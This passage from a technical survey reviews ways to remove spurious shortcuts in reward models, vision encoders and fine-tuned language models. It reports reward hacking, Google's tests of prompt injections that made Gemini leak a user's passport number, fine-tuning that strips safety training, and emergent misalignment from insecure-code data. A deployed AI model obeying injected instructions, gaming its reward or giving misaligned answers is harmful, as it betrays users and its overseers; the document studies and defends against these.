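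Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of *N* answers. A larger *N* gives a bad answer with a high score more chances to be chosen. With 4 answers, a judge preferred the answer chosen with Crome to the one chosen with the ordinary model in 28% of cases, and the reverse in 14%. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. The ratio was about two to one in both cases, so Crome's relative advantage didn't grow with *N*. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which optimizes more strongly against a reward model.

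When the spurious feature is known, the pairs can target it directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the padded, vague or flattering version is labelled as worse. The reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while RewardBench accuracy held up. Labelling the exaggerated version as worse makes sense for padding, but it could teach the model to penalise lists too heavily. People often prefer lists, so a tie label would be safer for them.

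### Static accuracy and the model trained afterwards

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested several kinds of adversarial training on reward models, on retrievers, which find relevant passages for a search, and on rerankers, which sort those passages. All three score texts, so a successful attack can be clearly defined in the same way for each. For most of the attacks, success means that a bad text outscores a good one.

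They trained the models on small random edits, gradient-guided token swaps, inserted sentences and changes to the embeddings. For altered text, they added a penalty whenever the altered version *y*′ scored higher than the original:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The weight *w* sets the strength of the training. A "combined" version used all four kinds of change. The table gives attack success rates for reward models with 3 billion parameters, followed by two measures on unaltered text:

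| | No adversarial training | Embedding changes | Inserted sentences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 93.3% | 89.0% | 85.0% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 92.7% | 92.0% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Development loss | 0.184 | 0.174 | 0.173 | 0.177 |
| Accuracy on two benchmarks | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |

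The attacks were strong, with up to 512 rounds of edits. Combined training made them harder to carry out but didn't stop them, and it hardly helped against plausible word swaps, which it hadn't included. It changed static accuracy only slightly. Reward models lost 0.4 points, while retrievers gained 0.7 and rerankers gained 0.9.

Tamber and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on the scores of reward models of the same size, reusing the adversarial training strengths they had tuned on the smaller models. At the high strength, the reward model's development loss, which measures errors on held-out ordinary pairs, was worse than without adversarial training. Even so, a judge preferred answers from the language model trained on its scores in 46.5% of comparisons and answers from the one trained on the ordinary reward model's scores in 42.5%, with the rest tied. With a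 stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. Medium-strength training gave similar results, although its development loss was lower.

A likely explanation is that the development set contains ordinary answers, while reinforcement learning moves the language model towards unusual ones. A reward model can become slightly worse at ranking ordinary answers but much harder to fool with unusual ones. Choosing a reward model by development loss could therefore reject the one that trains the better language model, much as tuning on average accuracy rejects settings that protect the worst group.

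The improvement is modest and was judged by another language model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so a judge may share the reward model's shortcuts. None of the attacks targeted length or formatting. The experiment is good evidence that robustness helps the language model trained afterwards, but weaker evidence that it removes the length shortcut.

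Making a reward model larger doesn't solve the problem. Tamber and colleagues attacked versions of one reward model with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and found that inserted sentences succeeded more often as size increased, although the 3-billion-parameter version was generally the hardest to fool.

### Separating features and editing the reward head

Other methods change how the reward model uses its embedding instead of training it on altered answers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the embedding into two parts, *z*<sup>c</sup> and *z*<sup>nc</sup>. Only *z*<sup>c</sup>, the causal part, reaches the layer that computes the score. The training objective, slightly simplified, is

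$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{info}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}}-\lambda_3 L_{\text{adv}}$$

*L*<sub>pref</sub> is the usual preference loss, *L*<sub>info</sub> limits how much information each part can hold, and *L*<sub>rec</sub> requires the two parts together to reproduce the original embedding. *L*<sub>adv</sub> is the loss of a small adversary trained to predict preferences from *z*<sup>nc</sup>, while the model learns to make that prediction fail. This is a form of adversarial training, but it doesn't need to search for altered inputs, which is the step that takes the most compute.

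Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When the phrase no longer indicated quality, their reward model's accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness questions was 1.7 points lower than after training on clean data, while an ordinary reward model's was 11.4 points lower. On maths problems, a language model trained on their reward model's scores got 74.0% of answers right, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training. Their reward model's average scores also varied little with answer length. The ordinary models favoured shorter answers on these problems, so a fixed penalty on length would have strengthened that bias.

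It is less clear why the method works. In most preference data, length helps predict which answer people prefer, so the adversary discourages the model from storing length in *z*<sup>nc</sup>. This should push length towards the part that determines the score. The limit on information may counteract this, but the objective alone doesn't guarantee that spurious features end up in *z*<sup>nc</sup>.

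HARVE edits a finished reward model without any further training. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, use the fact that the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final embedding, *r* = *w*·*h*. They start with pairs that match a good answer with a version rewritten to contain a known flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats. For the pairs in which the model prefers the flawed version, they average the difference between the bad and good answers' embeddings. This gives one direction for each type of flaw. They then reduce the weights along those directions:

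$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where *P* projects onto the space that the directions span. With α = 1, the score ignores these directions. The chosen values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so the edited models mark answers down for features that used to raise their scores.

RewardHackBench has 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 types of flaw and holds out 967 of the pairs for testing. Across eight reward models, the share of targeted-flaw pairs in which the model preferred the good answer rose by 15 to 36 percentage points. Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points over the original models and 13.7 over the better of two fine-tuning methods. The fine-tuning mixed these examples with general preference data, so it is a weaker baseline than a full adversarial search.

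HARVE used at most about 160 labelled pairs to find its directions, which takes a few hundred forward passes. But accuracy on the flaws it didn't target fell in three of the eight models, by up to 1.9 points. One model's accuracy on hard maths comparisons also fell, from 36.2% to 28.9%. In the benchmark's legal and policy pairs, good and bad answers are almost the same length, so the gains there don't show that HARVE can remove a length shortcut.

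### Named and unnamed shortcuts

Reward models are well suited to worst-case training, partly because the developer who trains one controls the data, the loss and all the weights. Software can identify the most familiar shortcuts by counting words or detecting lists, so the group labels that cost $10,000 in the earlier fine-tuning example cost almost nothing here. The spurious feature is also easy to edit. For example, a language model can pad an answer while leaving its content mostly intact.

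The worst case is also more likely to occur in use, because reinforcement learning trains a language model to produce whatever the reward model overvalues. A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand can become common after this training, so tripling the compute is easier to justify.

For length, padding and flattery, controlled pairs are the most direct choice, because they let the developer specify which difference shouldn't affect the score. They are also more precise than methods such as the one in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which estimates how the score depends on length and corrects for it. A correction based on length alone can't distinguish useful detail from padding. A developer with a finished reward model and some labelled examples of a flaw can try HARVE first, since it takes few resources.

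When nobody can name the shortcut, Crome still works if a language model can name the core features. Otherwise the developer has to search for answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Adv-RM finds them through disagreement between reward models, while *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to guide a language model's choice of words. A language model trained on the normal preferences writes good answers, choosing likely words that lower the reward model's score. Another, trained on reversed preferences, writes bad answers with words that raise the score. The method does this for only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which strongly influence training, and adds the successful attacks to the data.

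The retrained models generally lost less accuracy when answers contained padding, repetition, capital letters or misspellings, although Pathmanathan and Huang hadn't specified these features during training. The models also remained accurate on unaltered answers. The same approach may extend beyond style. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses an opponent that produces convincing errors to train a model that checks reasoning step by step.

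All these searches need an independent source of judgement about which answers are good. Adv-RM gets it from a second reward model, Crome from a language model's list of core features, and Pathmanathan and Huang from language models trained on the same preferences as the reward model. If annotators consistently mistake confident writing for correct writing, all three sources may repeat the mistake, in which case confident but wrong answers will count as good in the search. Finding that kind of shortcut takes evidence from outside the preference data, such as fact-checks of the highest-scoring answers.

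## Why the method is hard to apply to a model someone else trained

Most companies that use AI don't control the model's data, loss or weights, as the developer of a reward model does. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms said they were already using AI. A third of their AI applications came from other companies, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. According to CMS's *BoE/FCA*, the top three suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms reported, so a shortcut in one supplier's model can reach many firms.

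Full worst-case training has five requirements, and each level of access meets them to a different extent:

| Requirement | Control of pretraining | Open weights | Embeddings only | Text in and out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the model | Yes | Yes | Only for the small model on top | No |
| Influence over the data that taught the shortcut | Yes | Only over later training data | No | No |
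| Group labels for that data | Possible, but far too expensive | Only for the user's own data | Only for the user's own data | Only for the user's own data |
| Compute at the model's full size | Yes | If the user can pay | Only for computing the embeddings | No training to pay for |
| A repair that lasts | Yes | Yes, on a saved copy | Until the provider changes the model | Until the provider changes the model |

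Not all of these are strictly necessary.

### Gradients and compute

Searching for bad inputs doesn't require gradients. For *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind built highly successful attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than 10 dollars each, by sending it queries and scoring its answers. A customer could do the same but couldn't train the model on the results, unless the provider fine-tunes its closed model on examples that customers upload, as OpenAI does with GPT-4o. In that case, the provider computes the gradients.

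Training needs compute at the model's full size only if it has to run through the whole model. A user who trains a classifier on stored embeddings runs the large model once per example. But every attack step on the pixels still has to run through the whole encoder (the part that turns images into embeddings), as it does with low-rank adapters.

Single-step attacks require less computation than multi-step attacks. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared the two for fine-tuning on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. Peak accuracy under attack differed between the two methods by less than one percentage point for perturbations up to 8/255 and by 3.2 points at 12/255. Catastrophic overfitting never occurred when only the last layer was trained.

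### Shortcuts inherited from pretraining

Influence over the pretraining data is harder to replace. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, provide the main evidence that users inherit shortcuts from it. They gave CLIP the images in Waterbirds and CelebA, and gave the language model Llama-2 the texts in CivilComments and MNLI, with only a prompt to define each task. They also trained classifiers on labelled data, using CLIP's embeddings for the images and those of a smaller language model, RoBERTa, for the texts. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

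| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 59.4% | 77.7% | 59.3% | 76.5% |
| Average-loss training | 70.7% | 54.8% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.9% | 82.5% | 72.7% | 72.8% |
| Prompting for Robustness | 91.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| Group DRO with human labels | 93.2% | 90.8% | 80.2% | 81.5% |

In Setlur and colleagues' tests, prompted foundation models did worse than ordinarily trained ones on Waterbirds and CivilComments but better on CelebA and MNLI, by 23 and 9 points. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that prompted models do no better. Comparing groups within each dataset gives stronger evidence of an inherited shortcut. CLIP's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.0%, 33 points above its accuracy on the worst group, although nobody had trained it on Waterbirds.

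Setlur and colleagues compared three sizes of CLIP and eight of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or widened with larger models and more pretraining data.

Describing the spurious feature in the prompt and telling the model to ignore it did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy, which rose by 9 points on CelebA, fell by 6 on CivilComments and rose by 2 or less on the other two datasets. Putting 128 labelled examples in the prompt raised average accuracy on the text tasks, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed on CivilComments and fell on MNLI.

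### Why more data may not help

CLIP learns by *contrastive pretraining*, which moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Setlur and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which the label *y* and the spurious feature *c* are each +1 or −1 and agree with probability *p*. An image contains *c* exactly, but it contains *y* only with added noise. Each caption names either the label ("waterbird") or the spurious feature ("water"). The loss is

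$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\big[\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\big(\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\big)^2\Big]$$

where φ(*x*) is the embedding of image *x* and ω(*t*) is the embedding of caption *t*. The first term rewards a match between an image and its own caption, and the second penalises large matches with captions drawn at random.

When 95% of the images captioned "waterbird" show water and 95% of those captioned "water" show a waterbird, the two captions accompany almost the same images, and the best linear solution gives them identical embeddings. The model then always gives the same answer whether it is asked about the bird or the background. For a waterbird on land, that answer can be right about only one of them. If the core feature is noisy, the image embedding depends mostly on the spurious feature, so the answer is right about the background. Setlur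 and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy on the label then falls below 50%, even with unlimited data.

Real models do better than the simplified version in the proof. In every Waterbirds group, CLIP identified the bird correctly at least 59% of the time and the background at least 90% of the time. If it always gave the same answer to both questions, these figures could total at most 100% for waterbirds on land, because only one answer could be right for each image. Real captions can also mention both the bird and its surroundings, which the simplified version rules out. The proof still shows how a shortcut can persist when extra data repeat the same correlation.

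### Tests on newer models

Sarridis and colleagues confirm the result for model size. Across 26 comparisons that changed only model size, the larger model did better on ImageNet in 25. On the worst group of UrbanCars, it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

Their results for data are different. The rank correlation between the amount of pretraining data and worst-group accuracy was 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, because worst-group accuracy can rise while the gap between it and average accuracy stays the same. Sarridis and colleagues also covered 24 training datasets, so their evidence on data is better, although larger datasets tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways too.

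A user can't infer any of this from a model's general accuracy. Three of the models scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, but 31%, 74% and 86% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 kinds of spurious correlation, drawn from questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. The best model got 37.1% right. Low scores were likely because of how the questions were chosen, and models released since mid-2025 may do better. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, apparently even for correlations that those examples didn't include. Someone with open weights may therefore be able to make a model rely less on spurious correlations without its pretraining data.

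### What broad pretraining adds

Foundation models have often learnt the core feature as well as the shortcut. When Setlur and colleagues used group DRO to train a last layer on CLIP's embeddings, both average and worst-group accuracy rose with the scale of the model and its pretraining data. A network trained from scratch on Waterbirds would have to learn what a waterbird on land looks like from 56 pictures, whereas CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of images. Broad pretraining also helps with other changes in the data, such as blurred or noisy images.

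These benefits make it less essential to influence the pretraining data. If the core feature is already in the embedding, a user only has to train a small model to rely on it. But fine-tuning the whole network can undo the benefit. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that models pretrained on OpenAI's data or on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image-text pairs, lost much of their robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet. A much lower learning rate didn't prevent this.

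### Group labels from the model itself

Even the developer can't realistically label the pretraining data by group, but a user needs labels only for the data used to repair the model. Foundation models can often supply these labels. When Setlur and colleagues used the models to predict the spurious feature instead of the label, worst-group accuracy was between 87% and 95%.

Their remedy, *Prompting for Robustness*, has two steps:

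1. Describe the spurious feature in a prompt, and have a foundation model say whether each labelled training example contains it.
2. Combine those answers with the labels to form groups, and train a classifier on fixed embeddings with group DRO.

The method's worst-group accuracy was at most 2.7 points below that of group DRO with human labels. In theory, the excess error on the worst group has two parts, one that shrinks as the training set grows and another that depends on how often the foundation model misidentifies the spurious feature. The method therefore works best when the feature is easy to see and describe.

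Setlur and colleagues also tried Prompting for Robustness on chest X-rays, to detect a collapsed lung. The spurious feature was a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. GPT-4V marked the drains in 2,400 images. Average-loss training scored 76.1% on average but 51.8% on the worst group. Prompting for Robustness raised the worst-group score to 68.6%. Since GPT-4V also defined the groups, and there were no public labels to check them against, its mistakes could distort both worst-group scores.

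A hospital could use this method on a frozen model without asking radiologists to label every image, but it would still have to know that drains were a problem and get embeddings from the vendor.

### Robust models for others to build on

Developers can also do the compute-heavy adversarial training once and release the result. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that this can work in a simplified setting. The model is a transformer without the usual non-linear steps, and each task is to separate two bell-shaped clusters of points. After adversarial pretraining on many such tasks, a deep enough model can learn a new one from *N* unaltered examples in its prompt. The gap between its error under attack and the lowest error any classifier could achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. Ordinary pretraining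 can't achieve this, even with unlimited data.

The best classifier under attack may still rely more on a spurious feature. In Kumano's setting its weights are

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where μ contains the features' means, Σ is their covariance and τ grows with the perturbation budget. Suppose the bird has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and the background has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. Without an attack (τ = 0), the weights are 4 and 0.5, and the background contributes a fifth of the average score. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.4, and it contributes half. This is the same effect of scale that Moayeri and colleagues describe.

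Robust encoders are available for real images. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) presents ΔCLIP, which was trained adversarially from the start of pretraining. Earlier robust versions of CLIP were only briefly tuned adversarially on ImageNet, which made them much less accurate on unaltered images. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of adversarial tuning to CLIP's text encoder.

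Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested whether people who build on such encoders keep the robustness. They connected several to a language model with 7 billion parameters, following the LLaVA design, and trained the connecting layer and the language model while the encoder stayed frozen. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about images, with a budget of 8/255 for the attack:

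| Image encoder | Training of the other parts | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | Ordinary | 54.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | Adversarial | 36.5% | 0% |
| CLIP with short adversarial tuning (FARE) | Ordinary | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| CLIP-style model with adversarial pretraining | Ordinary | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| CLIP-style model with adversarial pretraining | Adversarial | 49.4% | 30.2% |

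Most of the robustness comes from the encoder, and ordinary training of the other parts doesn't remove it. Adversarial training on top of ordinary CLIP failed completely. Updating the robust encoder as well during adversarial tuning cut the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

None of this shows that robust encoders rely on fewer shortcuts. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on naturally occurring hard cases, and robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of them. A hospital worried about image tampering has good reason to choose a robust encoder. If its concern is differences between its sites, it should compare the worst-group accuracy of robust and ordinary encoders first.

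### Google's adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini

Developers of closed models can include adversarial training in their own fine-tuning. Google did this for Gemini 2.5 to protect it from prompt injections in emails, calendar entries and other material. It generated varied conversations and inserted attacks that worked. To collect safe answers, it warned the model about such attacks and kept only the answers that carried out the user's actual request. Google trained Gemini on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

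The first test looked excellent. On 1,799 prompts with attacks built against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, which tried to make it reveal a user's passport number:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
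| Actor-Critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The adversarial training included the email tool but not the calendar. Protection against random tokens carried over fully to the calendar, but protection against TAP hardly did. The two versions also differ in general ability, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The researchers note that more capable models can be easier to attack because they follow instructions better.

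They saw no loss of general ability and call adversarial training necessary but not sufficient. Adding a warning to the prompt after the untrusted text cut the TAP attack's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. A customer with text-only access can also add such a warning, but a general ban on revealing private data would block some legitimate requests.

### What survives later fine-tuning

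Fine-tuning a robust model in the ordinary way usually makes it less robust. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) examined 231 models across seven fine-tuning methods and found that they gained accuracy on the new task by learning non-robust features.

How much robustness remains after fine-tuning depends on which weights change. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) fine-tuned adversarially pretrained image models without attacks, and all the methods kept some robustness. On Caltech256, training only the last layer kept at least 20 points more robustness than the other methods, with similar ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it had no such advantage and was less accurate, probably because the frozen features suited that task less well. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022), training only the last layer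 kept the most robustness after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and the least after pretraining on ImageNet.

The provider's perturbation budget also limits inherited robustness. One model in *Initialization Matters* was adversarially pretrained with a budget of 4/255. After only its last layer was adversarially trained on a dataset of dog breeds, its accuracy was 73.5% under attacks of that size, but only 30.9% at 8/255.

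Users who start from an ordinary model can try to add robustness themselves. Training only the last layer adversarially gave less than 5% accuracy under attack, and using CLIP instead of a model pretrained on ImageNet didn't help. Training all the weights works better, but *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that it often gave poor accuracy even with small budgets, and proposes changing the budget during training. Huang and colleagues got good results on ImageNet from ordinary pretrained models, so a robust starting point isn't always essential when the user has all the weights and a large dataset.

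Language models can lose their safety training in a similar way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier findings that fine-tuning on even harmless, general-purpose data partly removes safety training, and that lists and mathematical formats are among the most damaging. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the loss to a small set of directions in the weights. Strengthening those directions before fine-tuning needs no extra training and lowered attack success by 11 to 54 percentage points. These experiments concern refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about spurious features.

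When a provider updates its model, a user with open weights can keep using the old copy. A user with access only to embeddings has to retrain the small model whenever the encoder changes, because the same coordinate may represent something different in the new embedding. A user with text-only access can only retest the prompt and filters.

### What providers would have to disclose

Companies already want more information about the models they buy. In responses to the Bank of England, firms asked for closer scrutiny of other companies' models and data, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). To judge the risk of an inherited shortcut, a user would need at least:

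- **Pretraining data:** the sources, the amount and the filtering, since these predict worst-group accuracy better than the number of parameters does.
- **Results by group:** accuracy for each combination of label and known spurious feature, including cases with several such features, together with the prompts used.
- **Adversarial training:** the stage at which it took place, the kinds of attack, and the norm and perturbation budget where these apply.
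- **Attacks on the released version:** success rates for attacks built against that version, because old attacks can make a model look much safer than it is.
- **Fine-tuning:** how much robustness remained after the kinds of fine-tuning that customers commonly use.
- **Changes:** a version number, advance notice of updates and a period in which the old version stays available.

Even a provider that published all of this couldn't list every spurious feature that matters to a particular customer. For example, the maker of a general medical model doesn't know which of a hospital's scanners serves the emergency department. The hospital therefore also needs permission to run its own labelled X-rays through the model so that it can compare error rates between scanners. For that comparison, it needs a score for each image, not just a written report.

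## Repairing a model through its weights, embeddings or prompts

When a hospital finds a shortcut in a vendor's model, its access to the model determines which repairs it can make. With open weights, it can stop fine-tuning from adding a shortcut or remove one afterwards. If it receives only embeddings, it can train a small model on them. If it has only text access, it can change what it sends and decide which answers to trust.

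### Blocking a shortcut during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model a trait that its training examples happen to share. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The effect did not appear when the training examples presented the same code as educational. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues conclude in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the model picks up the malicious persona behind the examples, and they treat that persona as a spurious feature.

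Their method, GRASP, needs no labels for the trait. It uses low-rank adapters and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the adapters on the whole dataset in the ordinary way.
2. For each adapted weight matrix, find the direction in which the update is largest. A unit vector *v* describes what the matrix reads along this direction, and a unit vector *u* describes what it writes.
3. Discard the adapters and keep only these directions.
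4. Fine-tune again from the beginning, removing from every gradient the part that lies along the direction.

If *G* is the gradient for one matrix, the removal is

$$G \leftarrow G - \langle G,\, u v^\top\rangle\, u v^\top$$

For example, if *u* and *v* both point along the first coordinate, a gradient with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3) becomes one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 3). The pretrained weight in the top-left corner doesn't change, so the model keeps what it learned along that direction in pretraining but can't learn to rely on it more.

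GRASP assumes that the largest direction contains the trait and not the task. The argument is that the trait pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many ways. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the overlap between the direction found and the true one is at least

$$1-\frac{2\,\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}}-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

where ‖μ<sub>T</sub>‖ is the strength of the task's average gradient, ᾱ<sub>S</sub> is the strength of the trait's, *r*<sub>T</sub> is the number of directions over which the task spreads, and *N* is the number of examples. If the trait is five times as strong as the task and the task spreads over 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9 with enough data. If the trait is weak or the task is narrow, the bound guarantees nothing.

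In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters on insecure code and asked it eight general questions 100 times each. They compared GRASP with a version that finds the direction from labelled answers:

| Training | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, incoherent answers removed | Insecure code when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
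| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0% | 0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0% | 0% | 92.3% |

After three epochs, GRASP had removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of task performance (92.3 versus 93.9). But the task was writing vulnerable code, so the 98% measures a narrow skill rather than general usefulness. The model gave no misaligned answers out of 800, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.4%.

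GRASP also worked well on smaller models, though less completely. It cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Another model was fine-tuned on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. Its chance of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 33.6% to 47.3% with ordinary training, but only to 39.7% with GRASP. For the substance of its financial advice, the model scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary training, both below its score of 1.69 before fine-tuning.

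GRASP takes two fine-tuning runs, which would cost about $25 in compute at the rate in the earlier fine-tuning example, and the projection adds almost nothing to that. None of the tests used a dataset like Waterbirds or MultiNLI, in which a spurious feature separates one label from another. In the insecure-code and medical data, the trait was present in every example, which makes it easier to find in the largest direction.

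### Compressing the update afterwards

Practitioners can also remove a shortcut after fine-tuning if they have the weights from before and after. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtract the old weights from the new ones and split the difference into ranked pieces by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The method keeps only the pieces with the largest σ<sub>i</sub> and adds them back to the old weights. This requires no training and no access to the fine-tuning data, so it also works on a model that somebody else fine-tuned from public weights.

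They tested three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments and on three tasks that compare pairs of texts, where the spurious feature is how many words the texts share. They measured the gap in accuracy between the groups where the shortcut works and those where it fails. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the pieces reduced this gap by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and task, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The abstract reports up to a fivefold reduction, but 68% is only about threefold.

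The method compresses the update without group labels, but someone still has to choose how much of the update to keep. Sun and Troitskii chose the best amount using the same group-balanced validation data on which they reported their results, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

These results seem to contradict GRASP, which looks for the spurious trait in the largest piece of the update. Sun and Troitskii find the shortcut among the smallest pieces, and when they removed the largest ones instead, accuracy fell faster than the gap. A likely reason is that the spurious trait in GRASP is more consistent. A malicious persona appears in every example and conflicts with the model's earlier safety training, so it changes the weights a lot, while a mention of religion in an online comment is a weaker and less regular clue.

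The kind of fine-tuning may matter too. Sun and Troitskii changed all the weights. When they trained low-rank adapters instead, the gap between groups stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody has tested both methods on the same model and data, so practitioners have to measure the gap after trying either one.

Neither method is designed to remove a shortcut the model learnt in pretraining. GRASP preserves the pretrained weights, and compression moves the model back towards them. In one test, Sun and Troitskii put a marker on every negative film review, so the model learnt little from fine-tuning except the marker. Compression then raised accuracy from about 51% to 87%, but only by restoring the original model, which had not been trained on the marker.

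### Asking for the shortcut during training

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its provider can change the training prompts but not the gradients. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add to every training prompt an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when the model is in use.

They tried this on restaurant reviews that Llama 3 8B had to score from 0 to 4. In training, every review that mentioned the ambience had a score of 3 or 4, and all the others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed the pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Naming the wrong feature, such as food, worked much worse.

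*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, suggests that this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. This fits the theory behind GRASP, in which a surprising trait produces large gradients.

The method needs only one ordinary fine-tuning run and no group labels, but the customer has to name the shortcut. The instruction's wording also matters. In a test on flattery, an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct became much less effective when its first word changed from "Behave" to "Respond". Wichers and colleagues suggest trying candidate instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. On the restaurant reviews, the amount of unwanted behaviour an instruction produced before training had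 a correlation of 0.90 with how well it worked.

### Retraining the last layer

Even with access to all of a model's weights, it can be better to change only some of them. Octadion and colleagues fine-tuned a whole network with group DRO and raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8% on Waterbirds and from 39.6% to 47.0% on CelebA. Retraining only the last layer raised it more.

The reason is that a network can learn the core feature and still base its answers on the spurious one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, demonstrated this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds and testing them twice, once on ordinary images and once with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

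| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in all | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

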